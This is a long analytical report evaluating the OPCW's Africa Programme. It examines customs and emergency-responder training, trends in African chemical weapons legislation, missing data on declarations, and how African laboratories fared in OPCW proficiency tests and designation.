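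Donors pay for much of this training. The United States funded a conference on customs control in Brazzaville in May 2023, France contributed to the 2025 workshop in the Netherlands, and Canada paid for a project in which African customs schools would train one another. Across the whole programme, by contrast, the OPCW's regular budget covered 83 per cent of costs between 2014 and 2019. Donor projects end when their funding runs out, which may explain why the customs events look like separate events rather than a continuing series. They are also expensive for their size. The Secretariat budgeted €165,000 for the Brazzaville conference, which 53 people attended, so if it spent the full amount, it paid about €3,100 per participant.

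### Emergency responders

Training for firefighters, medics, police and civil defence teams is the programme's most organised activity. The Secretariat runs it in cycles that usually last several months to over a year. Participants start online with the basic properties of chemical weapons and industrial poisons, then attend a practical course on protective suits, detection and decontamination. Another online course teaches them to use reference guides and organise command at the scene. The cycle ends with an advanced course and an exercise. In September 2024, 24 responders, mostly from French-speaking West and Central Africa, finished their cycle with a simulated emergency at a petrochemical plant in Mohammedia, Morocco.

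The longest-running regional project in the recent reports is at Jinja, Uganda, where a government centre for rapid deployment has hosted training for states in the East African Community since 2016. The United Kingdom provides money and the Czech fire service provides expertise. The seventh course, in December 2024, lasted ten days and had 35 participants from seven states. They practised emergency operations and took turns in command roles, because the aim is to produce instructors who can teach in their own countries. The Secretariat also holds online refresher sessions for instructors, most recently in April 2025, when 17 from six states took part.

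This project has produced some of the best evidence in the activity reports that training lasts. In July 2023 seven instructors from Burundi, Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania taught on a basic course for English-speaking African states in Lusaka, Zambia. East African instructors were also due to train teams from West, Central and Southern Africa before the continent's first joint chemical emergency exercise, which Algeria hosted later that year. Someone who can teach a course probably still has the skills, and other African states are using them. However, the evidence covers only a small group that the Secretariat chose, and it provides little information about the fire crews those instructors are supposed to have trained at home.

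The OPCW suspended all its training events in March 2020 because of the pandemic. It began converting courses to online formats in May and ran the first online replacements in June. By the end of August it had redesigned or newly developed nearly 20 courses. In-person events resumed gradually from late March 2022.

Two courses on taking samples in heavily contaminated places allow a rough comparison between online and in-person training. In July 2021 Algeria's forensic institute and the Secretariat taught the subject online to 47 African specialists from 17 states. In February 2025 Algeria hosted a course in Algiers for 25 people from 21 states. The online course reached nearly twice as many people, but people cannot learn to work in a sealed suit by watching a video. The Secretariat seems to agree, because it described online courses as a supplement to training in person and now uses them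 mainly for the theory at the start of a training cycle.

Attendance across a cycle is also a crude measure of how many people stay with the training. The 2023–2024 cycle for English-speaking states began online with 46 people and ended in July 2024 with a webinar for 20. Some of this drop was probably deliberate, since practical courses have fewer places. The police course on investigating incidents shrank from 18 people to 14 in about six months, and Mauritania dropped out. This suggests that losses could be large over several years, as trainees change jobs and governments reorganise.

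The Secretariat has also tried helping governments find their own weaknesses. Officials in Southern Africa can use its online self-assessment tool to assess the dangers from chemicals in their country and their capacity to respond. Fifteen states had used it by August 2022, and 11 of them had drawn up measures to improve their protection, rising to 12 a year later. These results are more informative than attendance figures because they record action by governments, but a list of measures still needs a budget and somebody to carry it out.

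### What happened after the courses

Attendance figures do not show whether customs officers remember their training or change jobs within a year. The OPCW could test participants at the end of a course and again a year later, but its yearly reports contain no such scores for customs officers or emergency responders. It could also follow their careers. The Secretariat already judges its peaceful-chemistry programmes partly by how participants' careers develop, according to the OPCW's *Progress Made and Review of the Status of Implementation of Article XI* (2025). Its best-known course, a two-month scheme for chemists and engineers, has had 639 participants since it began, and some of them later joined the Secretariat's staff. That reflects well on the course, but a government that nominated one of them to strengthen its own National Authority has lost an expert.

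The most important result of customs training is enforcement. The main texts of the OPCW's programme reports for 2020 to 2023 and for 2025 contain no record of an African officer stopping, seizing or turning back a consignment of scheduled chemicals, or of a refused licence or a prosecution. The closest evidence is in the 2020 report, where the Secretariat summarised what former trainees had reported doing at home. Some in Côte d'Ivoire reported new safety procedures for customs staff, and some in Nigeria reported better routine inspections of companies that import or use scheduled chemicals. These accounts are plausible, but they do not show officers enforcing controls at the border.

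This absence is weaker evidence of failure than it may seem. Reports on training are unlikely to mention seizures, and police may keep such cases confidential. Illegal shipments of scheduled chemicals through African ports may also be rare, leaving even excellent officers few to catch. In states without an implementing law, officers often have no legal ground to hold the goods, however well they know the schedules.

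Seizures are therefore a poor measure of success. Most trade in scheduled chemicals is legal, so a working control system mainly produces routine paperwork, such as notes from customs to the National Authority about ordinary imports. If a port sent no such notes before a course and forty in the year after it, that would be better evidence than a single dramatic seizure. The reports contain no count of this kind. The plans that customs officers take home from their courses could provide one if they required officers to record it, and the agenda of the regional meeting in June 2026 included whether officers had carried out those plans.

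A direct test of the training would also be inexpensive. A year after a course, the National Authority could place a few invoices for thiodiglycol, listed under a trade name but with its registry number, among the paperwork of officers who had attended and officers who had not. It could then count how many in each group phoned about them.

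## Laws passed and declarations filed

There is little public record of what trainees did after their courses. Laws are easier to track, because Article VII requires every state to tell the OPCW what it has adopted, and the Director-General reports the results to the Executive Council each year. The Secretariat has spent years explaining the Convention to African ministries and commenting on their draft laws. If that help made a large difference, the number of African states with complete laws should have grown.

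### The count since 2016

A comparable count cannot go back to the programme's first phase. The initial measures of 2013 replaced a yardstick that the States Parties considered obsolete and ineffective, according to the OPCW's overview of national laws for July 2025. Totals from before then measure something else. By the new yardstick, the 52 African members stood like this:

| Date of count | Law covers all initial measures | Law covers some | No law reported |
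|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | 23 | – | – |
| February 2020 | 25 | 10 | 17 |
| July 2022 | 23 | 10 | 19 |
| January 2023 | 23 | 10 | 19 |
| July 2023 | 25 | 9 | 18 |
| July 2024 | 25 | 9 | 18 |
| July 2025 | 25 | 11 | 16 |

The number of states with complete laws rose by two in nine years. The fifth phase started with 25 such states and was supposed to end with "a greater number", but it ended with 23. For the sixth phase, the Secretariat wanted 28 by the end of 2025. Djibouti and Togo joined the list within the first seven months, bringing the total back to 25, where it remained two years later. The Secretariat almost certainly missed its target, because reaching 28 would have taken three more complete laws in the last five months of the phase, after none in the previous 24 months.

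Between January 2023 and July 2025, the number of African states with no reported law fell from 19 to 16, as Djibouti, Namibia and Sao Tome and Principe left the group.

The 27 states without complete laws include some of the continent's larger economies. Nigeria, Ghana and Angola have partial laws, and Kenya and Tanzania have none on record. The count weights every state equally, so a law in the Comoros adds as much as a law in Kenya would, although Mombasa surely handles far more chemicals than any Comorian port.

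### How the Secretariat classifies a law

The classification starts from what governments report. Each year the Secretariat sends every member state a diplomatic note with a form, on which officials mark the measures their law covers. The Secretariat compares the answers with earlier ones, asks about any inconsistencies and puts each state in one of the table's three groups.

Some laws are hard to classify. A country may have put its ban on chemical weapons into a general penal code, where a definition of "precursor" would look out of place, or it may rely on a clause that gives treaty terms the same meaning in its own law. The Secretariat then asks the government how it treats the Convention's definitions and judges whether the law belongs under "some" or "all", though another lawyer could judge differently.

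By July 2025, 166 states worldwide had reported adopting legislation, but only 159 had sent the Secretariat any of the text. The Secretariat therefore had no text from which to judge the laws of at least seven states.

When a government does not reply, the Secretariat generally leaves its classification unchanged. As a result, five of Africa's 25 "complete" classifications are based on old information. Cameroon last updated its entry in 2019, the Republic of the Congo in 2018, the Central African Republic in 2014, Lesotho in 2012 and the Comoros in 2011. Lesotho and the Comoros did so before the members had agreed on the seven measures, so the Secretariat must have applied the measures to whatever the two governments had sent earlier. Those two classifications may be correct, but neither government has confirmed its own since.

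The group with no reported law includes both states that have reported having none and states that have never reported. In July 2022, the Secretariat had placed in this group all 14 African members that had never made a formal submission about their laws, along with five that had. Three years later, six of the 14 had still not made one: Benin, Chad, Equatorial Guinea, Eritrea, Somalia and Tanzania. Any of them could have a relevant statute that the OPCW does not know about.

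The middle group, states with partial laws, is just as broad, since it includes states with one measure and states with six. These laws are probably stronger than they look. Worldwide, 153 states report a full ban on chemical weapons in their law and 130 have all the initial measures, so roughly two-thirds of the 36 states with partial laws should have the ban.

A complete law can also go out of date. In June 2020 an amendment took effect that added new groups of nerve agents to Schedule 1, the Convention's most dangerous category of chemicals. Countries whose laws refer directly to the Convention's list did not need to change them, but those that had copied the list into their laws did. By July 2025 only 13 African states had made the change or confirmed that they did not need to, up from ten in July 2022. So for at least 12 of the 25 complete laws, the OPCW had no confirmation that the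 new agents were covered.

The count also does not measure whether anyone uses the law. The Comoros has a complete law but has sent nobody to the OPCW's recent courses. Nigeria has only a partial law, but former trainees there report better inspections of chemical companies. Nigeria probably has stronger controls in practice, though a ranking by laws would put the Comoros first.

### Why the number fell from 25 to 23

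The obvious published sources, including the Africa chapter of the overview by the OPCW (2022), do not explain the fall between 2020 and 2022. That chapter names the 23 states, but the OPCW's fifth-phase plan gave the figure of 25 without names, so it is not possible to see which states left the list.

The most likely cause is that the Secretariat corrected its records. The top group shrank by two, while the bottom group grew by two and the middle group stayed at ten. A government that had amended its law badly would normally have dropped to the middle group. A drop to the bottom suggests that the Secretariat no longer had a submission or a text to support the old classification. This is only an indication, because totals can hide moves in both directions. The timing is also consistent with corrections, since in 2020 the Secretariat introduced an online platform that lets it compare a state's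 new answers with its old ones, and by 2022 it was going back through the files of states whose answers did not match.

Some corrections raised the total. In the year to July 2022, after discussions and a review, the Secretariat "clarified" that Côte d'Ivoire's law covered all the initial measures. If this moved Côte d'Ivoire into the top group, there must have been at least three moves out of that group since early 2020 to leave a net loss of two.

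In July 2022 Djibouti had no law on record and had never made a submission. A year later it had made one, and the OPCW listed its law as complete after considering the submission and reviewing what it knew of the country's legal framework. Togo moved up from the middle group at the same time, and the OPCW explained both changes in the same sentence. Either country may have passed a new law in those twelve months, but the Secretariat did not report any new law or regulations for them. When Kyrgyzstan completed its legislation, by contrast, the Secretariat reported that the cabinet had adopted the missing regulations in August 2021.

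Both of the sixth phase's gains may therefore be cases where the OPCW learned of laws that already existed. The two states could even be the same two that dropped out after 2020. In that case, the number of African countries with complete laws has hardly changed since 2016, and the rises and falls in the table come from the OPCW's record-keeping.

### Drafts that do not become laws

Of the 29 African governments without a complete law in July 2022, 27 had reported a draft. Twenty-five had drafts with their ministries, and Nigeria and Sao Tome and Principe had bills before parliament. Eritrea and Rwanda had not started.

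Drafts moved slowly over the following three years. Of the 25 countries with drafts in ministries, only Djibouti and Togo had complete laws by July 2025, perhaps for the reasons above. Neither of the two bills in parliament had led to a complete law, and Eritrea and Rwanda still had no draft. Four governments had abandoned their drafts and planned to start again: Mozambique by July 2023, and the Gambia, Niger and Somalia according to the 2025 overview.

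Progress elsewhere was not much faster. Of the 61 states worldwide with drafts awaiting government approval in July 2022, five had complete laws three years later. So did two of the five states with bills before parliament, Maldives and the Philippines. The numbers are small, but states with a bill in parliament seem considerably more likely to complete their laws than those with a draft awaiting government approval.

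Some countries listed as drafting legislation may no longer be working on it. The 2025 overview lists Equatorial Guinea as having legislation "under development and consideration", but the country last updated that information in 2007. Benin's entry dates from 2017, and those of Gabon and Guinea from 2019.

The OPCW found in 2022 that legislation often stalls in the ministries, when the staff who know the draft leave and nobody takes it over. The Secretariat's legal advice is therefore aimed partly at the wrong step. Reviewing a draft improves the text, which can save time in parliament, but most of these drafts have not reached parliament. The OPCW's sixth-phase plan did allow for this problem by including awareness-raising for ministers and members of parliament in 15 states and an Influential Visitors Programme for three.

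Under that scheme the Secretariat invites officials and politicians from countries close to adopting a law to The Hague to settle remaining questions and plan the bill's passage. The only session in the year to July 2025 was for the Marshall Islands, whose delegation included three members of parliament. Perhaps few African bills were close enough to adoption to qualify.

### The Windhoek conference and three drafts

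On 28 and 29 April 2025 the Secretariat and the Namibian government held a conference in Windhoek for African states without complete laws. Twenty-three of the 27 attended, and the African Union Commission took part remotely. According to the OPCW's 2025 report on the programme, Deputy Director-General Odette Melono told the delegates that only 48 per cent of African members had enacted relevant legislation. That figure is correct for complete laws, but another nine states had partial ones at the last count, so about 65 per cent had enacted some relevant legislation.

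The organisers concentrated on persuasion. Delegates used scenarios and role play to work through what happens when a country tries to prosecute someone for a chemical weapons offence without a law that makes it a crime. They also practised answering colleagues who see no need for such legislation. This suits the problem better than another explanation of the seven measures would, because the delegates usually have to persuade a minister who has more urgent business. The Secretariat planned similar conferences for Asia in 2025 and for Latin America and the Caribbean in 2026.

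The number of complete laws did not change in the three months after Windhoek, but that is too soon to expect a parliament to act. A fairer test is what happened to the three African drafts that the Secretariat reviewed in the year to May 2025.

**Sao Tome and Principe** had been working on its legislation the longest. Its bill was before parliament in July 2022, but two years later it still had no law on record. The Secretariat commented on a draft in August 2024 and held a legislative review forum with the National Authority the following month. At these forums, officials and the Secretariat's lawyers go through the comments, look for gaps and agree on next steps. By July 2025 the country had sent the OPCW texts of legislation for the first time and moved to the middle group, but its new draft was still under consideration.

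**Namibia** received comments on its draft in April 2025, and its forum took place in the same month as the Windhoek conference. By July it too had moved to the middle group, though its draft was unfinished. Neither country's new draft had become law, so both probably moved up because the review had found older legislation.

**Seychelles** received written comments in November 2024. It had a partial law both before and after the review, and its draft was still pending in July 2025.

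None of the three had adopted a complete law by then, although all had received direct legal advice within the previous twelve months. The Secretariat does now know more precisely, from the reviews, which laws two countries have and which they lack. The sixth-phase plan provided for forums for six states over three years, and at that rate the Secretariat would need more than a decade to reach all 27.

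An earlier workshop, in February 2024, brought together eight Portuguese-speaking members, and three of them sent the Secretariat draft laws within months, according to the OPCW's overview for July 2024. Sao Tome and Principe was probably one of the three. This small workshop, for countries that share a language and often a legal tradition, drew drafts from a larger share of its participants than any of the yearly totals show, though a draft is not yet a law.

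### Africa beside other regions

The OPCW classifies laws by the same criteria everywhere, so Africa can be compared with the other regional groups from July 2022 to July 2025:

| Regional group | Members | Complete laws, 2022 | Complete laws, 2025 | No law reported, 2022 | No law reported, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 52 | 23 (44%) | 25 (48%) | 19 | 16 |
| Asia, including the Pacific | 56 | 33 (59%) | 38 (68%) | 10 | 7 |
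| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 17 (52%) | 18 (55%) | 6 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 23 (100%) | 23 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 26 (90%) | 26 (90%) | 0 | 0 |

Africa had the smallest share of states with a complete law in both 2022 and 2025. Because Eastern Europe had no room to improve, a fairer measure of progress is how many of the states that lacked a complete law in 2022 had one by 2025. That was two of 29 in Africa, five of 23 in Asia, and one of 16 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Africa did about as well as Latin America and clearly worse than Asia. Measuring from 2022 also slightly overstates Africa's progress, since that year was its low point. Africa had 25 states with a complete law in early 2020 and the same number in 2025.

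This comparison doesn't show that the Africa Programme does nothing for legislation, because the Secretariat helps the other regions too. It reviews their drafts, pairs their National Authorities with mentors and holds workshops. In March 2024 it brought together nine Pacific states, two of which then sent in drafts, and the next year it recorded Samoa's law as complete. The Secretariat partly credited Samoa's update to its closer contact with the Pacific.

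The countries also differ. Niger, where the army seized power in July 2023, is one of four African states that abandoned their draft laws. African governments that could easily pass a law may have done so before 2016, leaving the programme with the hardest cases. Nobody knows how many laws Africa would have without the programme.

The comparison still suggests that the programme did not have a strong effect on legislation, because Africa did not gain on other regions while the Secretariat was giving it special attention. A small effect of one or two laws could easily go undetected in these numbers, as could a larger effect on the quality of drafts that have yet to reach a vote.

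The effect is easier to see in reporting. In the year to July 2022, 16 African states updated the OPCW on their laws. In the next three years, 28, 30 and 30 did so, while the number in all other regions together rose proportionally less, from 89 to 108. The number of African states that had made at least one formal submission rose from 38 to 46. Reporting was an explicit aim of the programme's fifth phase, which planned talks with 12 African states a year about their submissions, so it is reasonable to credit the programme with part of the increase. But African reporting started from a very low level, and the Secretariat was also sending more reminders to all states.

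Better reporting is useful in itself, because a government that has filled in the form at least knows which measures it lacks. It also makes the count of laws harder to interpret. When more governments reply, the Secretariat finds laws it had missed and errors it had made, so the total can rise or fall even if no parliament has voted.

### Declarations and inspections

A state also has to report its trade and its plants every year, whatever its national law says, and accept inspectors at the larger plants. The dates on which declarations arrive would be strong evidence of whether a National Authority works. The Secretariat receives every declaration and so has those dates, but the Article VII overviews contain no figures on declarations filed or inspections received, for Africa or any other region. The Director-General's accounts of the Africa Programme contain no African breakdown either.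 These documents therefore do not show, even roughly, how many African states filed on time last year.

The OPCW's *Twenty-Fourth Regional Meeting of National Authorities of States Parties in Africa* (2026) lists an update on Article VI declarations on the agenda for the first day in Monrovia.

The plans treat declarations differently from laws. The sixth-phase plan included a course on declarations and inspections for ten states, but set no target for how many states would file, or file on time. This is a strange choice, because the National Authority that the Secretariat is training has much more influence over whether a declaration is filed by the end of March than over whether a law passes, which depends on ministers, parliaments and elections.

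The number of states with laws is a poor substitute for the missing figures on declarations. Even a state with a complete law can forget to file, and one without a law can still file if customs shares its records and importers answer the National Authority's letters. A law lets the National Authority require customs and importers to provide this information. Worldwide, 133 states now have full legal provisions for reporting trade in Schedule 2 chemicals, up from 98 in 2013.

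The overview's count of states with arrangements for the initial declaration of their plants fell from 177 in 2013 to 159 in 2025, although the counts for all the related measures rose. States rarely repeal laws, so the 2013 figure may have counted states that had actually submitted a declaration. The overview does not break the count down by region.

Even in complete filing data, a missing declaration can mean that a country traded no scheduled chemicals, traded them without noticing, or noticed but filed late. The second case is the one that matters for the programme, and it can already be checked against the exporting state's declaration. A yearly count of transfers to Africa that only one side declared would show whether customs officers and National Authorities were getting better at their jobs. The count need not name a company, chemical or state, so it should not conflict with the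 duty to protect business secrets.

Inspection numbers would be less useful. A low total for Africa would mostly reflect how little industry it has above the thresholds. A country's first inspection would be more informative, because inspectors can visit a plant only after the government has found and declared it. By July 2025, 118 states worldwide had full legal provisions for inspectors' access to plants and another 12 had partial ones. Some states with declarable plants had yet to report any. The OPCW did not say which regions those states were in. If any are African, their governments have promised to admit inspectors to plants whose owners may have no duty under national law to let them in.

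## Laboratories and the OPCW's proficiency tests

Twice a year the OPCW sends laboratories samples with chemicals hidden in them and publishes a grade for each laboratory that takes part. These grades are the only results of the Africa Programme that come from an outside examination. The count of laws is based on forms that governments fill in, and attendance figures measure only whether people turned up, but the tests require chemists to find the hidden compounds and prove that they are there.

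Laboratories that do well enough can become designated laboratories, which analyse real samples for the OPCW, such as those inspectors may collect after a suspected attack. The Secretariat gives these samples new codes before sending them out. Atas's slides on this network show two laboratories analysing material from the same site, so that each result can be checked against the other. There are separate designations for environmental samples, such as soil and water, and biomedical samples, such as blood. African laboratories have been working towards the environmental designation.

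### From sample to grade

For the test that ran from October 2025 to March 2026, a South Korean defence laboratory prepared samples containing seven chemicals for the participants to identify. They included thiodiglycol, a solvent used in making ink, and a breakdown product of the nerve agent soman. According to the OPCW (2026), 25 states nominated 32 laboratories, six of them African.

The analysis takes about two weeks. A chemist first extracts the compounds from the soil or water. A gas chromatograph then separates the mixture, and a mass spectrometer breaks each compound into charged fragments and measures their masses. The chemist identifies each compound by comparing its pattern of fragments with the OPCW's reference database. Some compounds will not pass through the instrument until the chemist has altered them with a reagent, so a laboratory that skips this step can miss them.

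The laboratory must also send enough data to prove each identification. Tanzania's Government Chemist reported six of the seven chemicals in this test, but the evaluators accepted none of them because its data were not good enough. A Hungarian military laboratory reported all seven and also had none accepted.

A Spanish defence laboratory marked the reports. The participants discussed the draft results with the Secretariat in February 2026 and had two weeks to comment. The grades work like this:

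- **A:** the laboratory proved all seven chemicals.
- **B:** it proved six of the seven.
- **C:** it proved more than it missed.
- **D:** it proved fewer than half.
- **F:** it reported a false positive, a chemical that the evaluators judged should not be there. (A late report earns an F with an asterisk.)

A laboratory that reports one false positive loses credit for everything it got right. The rule is severe but sensible, because a false positive in a real investigation could lead to a false accusation that a government had used a nerve agent. It also discourages guessing. After any error, a laboratory must explain the cause and what it has done about it before entering the next test. Laboratories that are not ready to be graded can enter on a trial basis, and the OPCW then publishes how many chemicals they proved were present without grading them.

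### Three good tests in a row

The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists the conditions for designation. A laboratory must be accredited to the international standard for testing laboratories, specifically for analysing chemical warfare agents and related compounds. It must have taken part in at least three of the last five proficiency tests, and its three most recent grades must be all A's, or two A's and a B.

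For example, the laboratory of Nigeria's food and drug agency, NAFDAC, scored a C in the spring test of 2025 and a B in the autumn test. The C disqualifies it until it has three newer grades. If it earns an A in each of its next two tests, its last three grades will be B, A and A, which is enough to qualify. If it earns another B first, it will need two A's after that, which adds about half a year. Final grades come out about five months after a test begins, so NAFDAC could not qualify before about March 2027 even with A's in both 2026 tests.

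Designated laboratories must take the proficiency test at least once a calendar year, with some exceptions. When one performs badly, the Director-General stops sending it real samples and suspends or withdraws its designation. On 23 March 2026 there were 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries, four of them suspended. The list does not identify the four, but exactly four laboratories have recent grades below the standard, in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. The Polish one had two A's before a C in spring 2025. Even a laboratory that teaches the subject can fall short. The Indian one, the Indian Institute of Chemical Technology in Hyderabad, taught an OPCW course to 15 African chemists in September 2024 and then scored a C in each of the next two tests.

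### Algeria's two years

On 4 April 2024 the OPCW designated the forensic institute of Algeria's gendarmerie, a military force with police duties. The OPCW handed over the certificate in July, and in November the institute shared the 2024 OPCW–The Hague Award, an annual prize that the OPCW gives jointly with the city.

The OPCW's 2025 reports give the date of the designation but not of the institute's first test, so they establish only a minimum for how long the institute took to qualify. It needed three good results in a row, and the last test before the designation was in autumn 2023. The first of the three must therefore have come by autumn 2022, 18 months before the designation, and the institute probably spent years preparing before that. For comparison, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, has taken the tests since 2001 and held its certification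 since 2003, according to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*.

The OPCW described the Algerian designation as the first by an African laboratory since 2006. Its 2025 report on the programme does not name the earlier laboratory, and the wording does not make clear whether that laboratory gained or lost its status in 2006. The most likely candidate, though this is a guess, is Protechnik Laboratories in Pretoria, part of the state arms company Armscor, because it works on chemical defence and has long been experienced enough to train other African chemists. If the guess is right, Africa's first designated laboratory lost its status and has not regained it, since no South African laboratory is on the current list.

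Algeria had help from Germany through the OPCW's scheme for pairing laboratories, in which a more advanced laboratory advises and trains a less advanced one that wants to enter the tests. The Algerian institute's partner was the German army's research institute for protection against chemical and other weapons. The last training took place in January 2025, and the OPCW then closed the project as a success.

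The next test began that April. The Algerian institute proved six of the seven chemicals, which would normally have earned a B, but it also reported 2-(N,N-diethylamino)ethanesulfonic acid. The evaluators classified this as a false positive, so the institute received an F, which the OPCW (2025) published on 13 August. Only two of the 17 regular participants earned an A in that test, and only two others proved as many as six chemicals, so the Algerian chemists were among the best at identifying the chemicals present.

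The institute did not enter the autumn test, and by 23 March 2026 it was no longer on the list of designated laboratories. The OPCW gave no reason, but the F is the obvious explanation. In May 2025 the network had 30 laboratories in 25 countries, according to *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*, an article by Dstl, Britain's defence laboratory. The March 2026 list has 29 laboratories in 24 countries, which is consistent with only Algeria having left.

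Africa had a designated laboratory for less than two years and is again the only regional group without one. The sixth phase met its target of one new designated laboratory, but the institute lost its designation within three months of the phase's end. If the ordinary rules apply, the institute needs three good grades after the F, so it could not regain its status before about August 2027.

The Director-General's report on international cooperation, dated 1 September 2025, nearly three weeks after the F, still presented the designation as the key outcome of the German project and did not mention the grade. A reader who relied on the OPCW's narrative reports would think Africa's laboratory was doing well, although the published grades showed otherwise.

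The institute's false positive suggests that support should continue for a few tests after a laboratory qualifies, because it has to pass again every year. A single false positive does not prove that the institute had lost its skills or that the Germans left too early.

### The laboratories still on the way

Six other African laboratories have entered recent tests:

| Laboratory | Spring 2025 test | Autumn 2025 test | Assisting laboratory |
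|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria, gendarmerie's forensic institute | F (6 of 7 proved, one false positive) | Did not enter | German army institute, until January 2025 |
| Nigeria, NAFDAC | C (5 of 7) | B (6 of 7) | VERIFIN, Finland |
| South Africa, Protechnik | Withdrew | B (6 of 7) | TNO, Netherlands |
| Morocco, gendarmerie's forensic institute | C (4 of 7) | C (5 of 7) | Brazilian army laboratory, under negotiation in 2025 |
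| Morocco, police laboratory | Did not enter | Trial (7 of 7) | Lawrence Livermore, United States |
| Kenya, Government Chemist | Did not enter | Trial (3 of 7) | VERIFIN, Finland |
| Tanzania, Government Chemist | Did not enter | Trial (0 of 7) | None reported |

Nigeria and Kenya received the most structured help, through a UK-funded project for African and Latin American laboratories seeking OPCW designation. Its sixth phase, which ended on 31 March 2025, supported one laboratory each in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria. VERIFIN, a Finnish institute that specialises in checking compliance with the Convention, worked with the two African laboratories, and a Spanish institute worked with the two in Latin America.

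The main activity was a set of practice tests, in which the assisting laboratories sent out samples, marked the results and discussed the mistakes online. In February 2025 two chemists from Kenya and two from Nigeria took a week-long course in Helsinki, and in March two from each country trained for the proficiency test at the OPCW's centre in the Netherlands.

Experts also visited Brazil and Chile in February 2025 to train staff on the laboratories' own instruments. The OPCW's reports list no such visit to Nairobi or NAFDAC during the same phase, though an earlier phase may have included one. If not, the African laboratories missed a useful part of the project, since a method that works on a well-maintained Finnish instrument may need many adjustments on an older one at home.

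At the end of the phase, the OPCW judged that the laboratories were making "steady progress". NAFDAC and the Brazilian laboratory both rose from a C to a B over the next two tests, which appears to support this judgement, but the autumn test seems to have been easier. Twelve of its 25 regular participants earned an A, compared with two of 17 in the spring. Of the 11 laboratories graded in both tests, 10 proved more chemicals the second time and none proved fewer. NAFDAC gained one chemical, the typical gain, so its better grade is weak evidence that the training worked.

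NAFDAC's level of performance is more impressive than its progress. In both tests it proved as many chemicals as the designated laboratories in Hyderabad, Japan and Romania, which are probably now suspended. It lost its A in the autumn because it could not adequately document a compound it had found. Eight other regular participants, including Protechnik, also failed to prove that compound.

Kenya's Government Chemist is much further behind. It reported four chemicals in its trial entry and proved three, which would have earned a D. That is reasonable for a laboratory new to the graded tests, but the project's stated purpose was designation, and the result is far from that standard. Staff numbers may be part of the reason, since Lawrence Livermore puts about twenty scientists on a test, while the Kenyan laboratory sent two people at a time to its courses.

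**Morocco** has two candidates. Its police laboratory may be the strongest in Africa, since it identified all seven chemicals in the autumn trial, which would have earned an A in a graded test. Its pairing with Lawrence Livermore had begun only in November 2024, with a two-day visit to check what the Moroccans had said about their laboratory and identify gaps. It is hard to know how much the pairing contributed, because a laboratory that does this well a year later was probably good already. The trial does not count towards designation, so the police laboratory still needs three good graded tests and could not qualify before about August 2027.

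The gendarmerie's laboratory has taken two graded tests and scored a C in both. In September 2025 it was still settling an agreement with a Brazilian army laboratory, which became Latin America's first designated laboratory in 2021. Germany is paying for this pairing. The Brazilian laboratory may be a good mentor because it qualified recently, so its staff should remember which steps were difficult.

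**Protechnik** hosted a two-week OPCW course in Pretoria in June 2024 for 20 chemists from 13 African states, while its own staff were receiving advice and on-site training from TNO, a Dutch research organisation. It withdrew from the spring 2025 test before receiving its samples and earned a B in the autumn test. That B can count towards designation if Protechnik's other grades in the run are all A's.

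Tanzanian chemists took an online OPCW course on proficiency testing in June 2024, and the country's Government Chemist found most of the chemicals in the autumn test. Its only problem was its supporting evidence, which training in writing test reports might improve fairly quickly.

### Courses, donated instruments and repairs

Most African laboratories do not take the tests. The Secretariat offers their chemists general courses, from a two-week online course on the basics to small classes abroad on a single technique. Africans took 15 of the 20 places at the 2024 course in Hyderabad, where they practised preparing samples and using a gas chromatograph with a mass spectrometer. Two courses in Helsinki that month had ten participants in total, four of them African. One taught a more advanced form of mass spectrometry, and the other taught the management practices a laboratory needs for accreditation.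 A laboratory needs both accreditation and good grades to be designated.

The online course on proficiency testing reaches more people, including 29 chemists from nine African states in June 2024. Five of those states (Algeria, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Tanzania) entered a laboratory in at least one of the two 2025 tests. The OPCW offered the course again in June 2025 and, according to its *Call for Applications for an Online Proficiency Testing Course* (2026), in April and May 2026.

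The Secretariat is also beginning to prepare African chemists to analyse biotoxins, poisons that living things produce. In July 2025 it announced a research fellowship for one African chemist at its centre in the Netherlands, with money from Monaco and South Korea. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's catalogue *OPCW institutional documents* lists an invitation to apply for a 2027 fellowship under October 2026.

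Trained staff also need working instruments. The OPCW's Equipment Exchange Programme arranges for institutions in one country to give used but functional equipment to institutions in another. In 2024 AGROLAB, a German company, gave laboratory devices and spare parts to Mwenge University in Tanzania, and in August it trained ten of the university's staff to use them. Including parts and training seems sensible, because an instrument that arrives without them may never be used. But the programme depends on offers from donors. The OPCW's account of the programme for the year to August 2025 lists no transfers, only the Secretariat's efforts to encourage donors.

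Repairs are a separate difficulty. A mass spectrometer needs a vacuum pump, clean gas and regular replacement parts, and the nearest service engineer may be in another country. African members asked for help with this, and in December 2024 the Secretariat held its first course on maintaining laboratory equipment, in Wrocław, Poland. Seven people, from Algeria, Botswana, Ghana, Libya, Malawi, Namibia and Tanzania, attended the five-day course, which covered basic prevention and repair. A small class makes sense for practical work, but the OPCW has not reported whether any instrument is running today because of the course. It could follow up simply by asking each laboratory how many days its main instrument was out of order in the year before the course and the year after.

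### What a grade leaves out

A laboratory cannot easily fake a proficiency test, because it does not know which chemicals the samples contain, a second laboratory in another country prepares them, and a third marks its report. The results list a code number for each participant, presumably so that the evaluators do not know whose work they are reading. Governments also cannot improve the result by reporting more diligently, as they can with their record on legislation. When Algeria's institute was designated, outsiders could be confident in its chemists' skill, and when it failed a test, the OPCW published that too.

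But the grade reflects a laboratory at its best, because the test dates are known months ahead. Armando Alcaraz, who leads Lawrence Livermore's work for the OPCW, told Forensic Magazine that his team becomes "a little anxious" as the test approaches and starts preparing its instruments. A laboratory may do worse with a sample that arrives without warning, when a pump has failed and the senior chemist is on leave.

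It is also hard to tell how much the Africa Programme contributed to a laboratory's grade. Most candidates are police, defence or regulatory laboratories that their governments already funded, and the Secretariat chose to help those that looked promising. Algeria's institute might have qualified without the German partner, but later.

For the programme as a whole, the larger limit is that the tests cover only one or two laboratories in a country. Only six African states had a laboratory in the 2025 tests, and only Morocco had two, so the grades give no information about the other 46 African members. Even in those six, a good grade for a police laboratory in the capital does not mean that anyone at the port can get a drum analysed.

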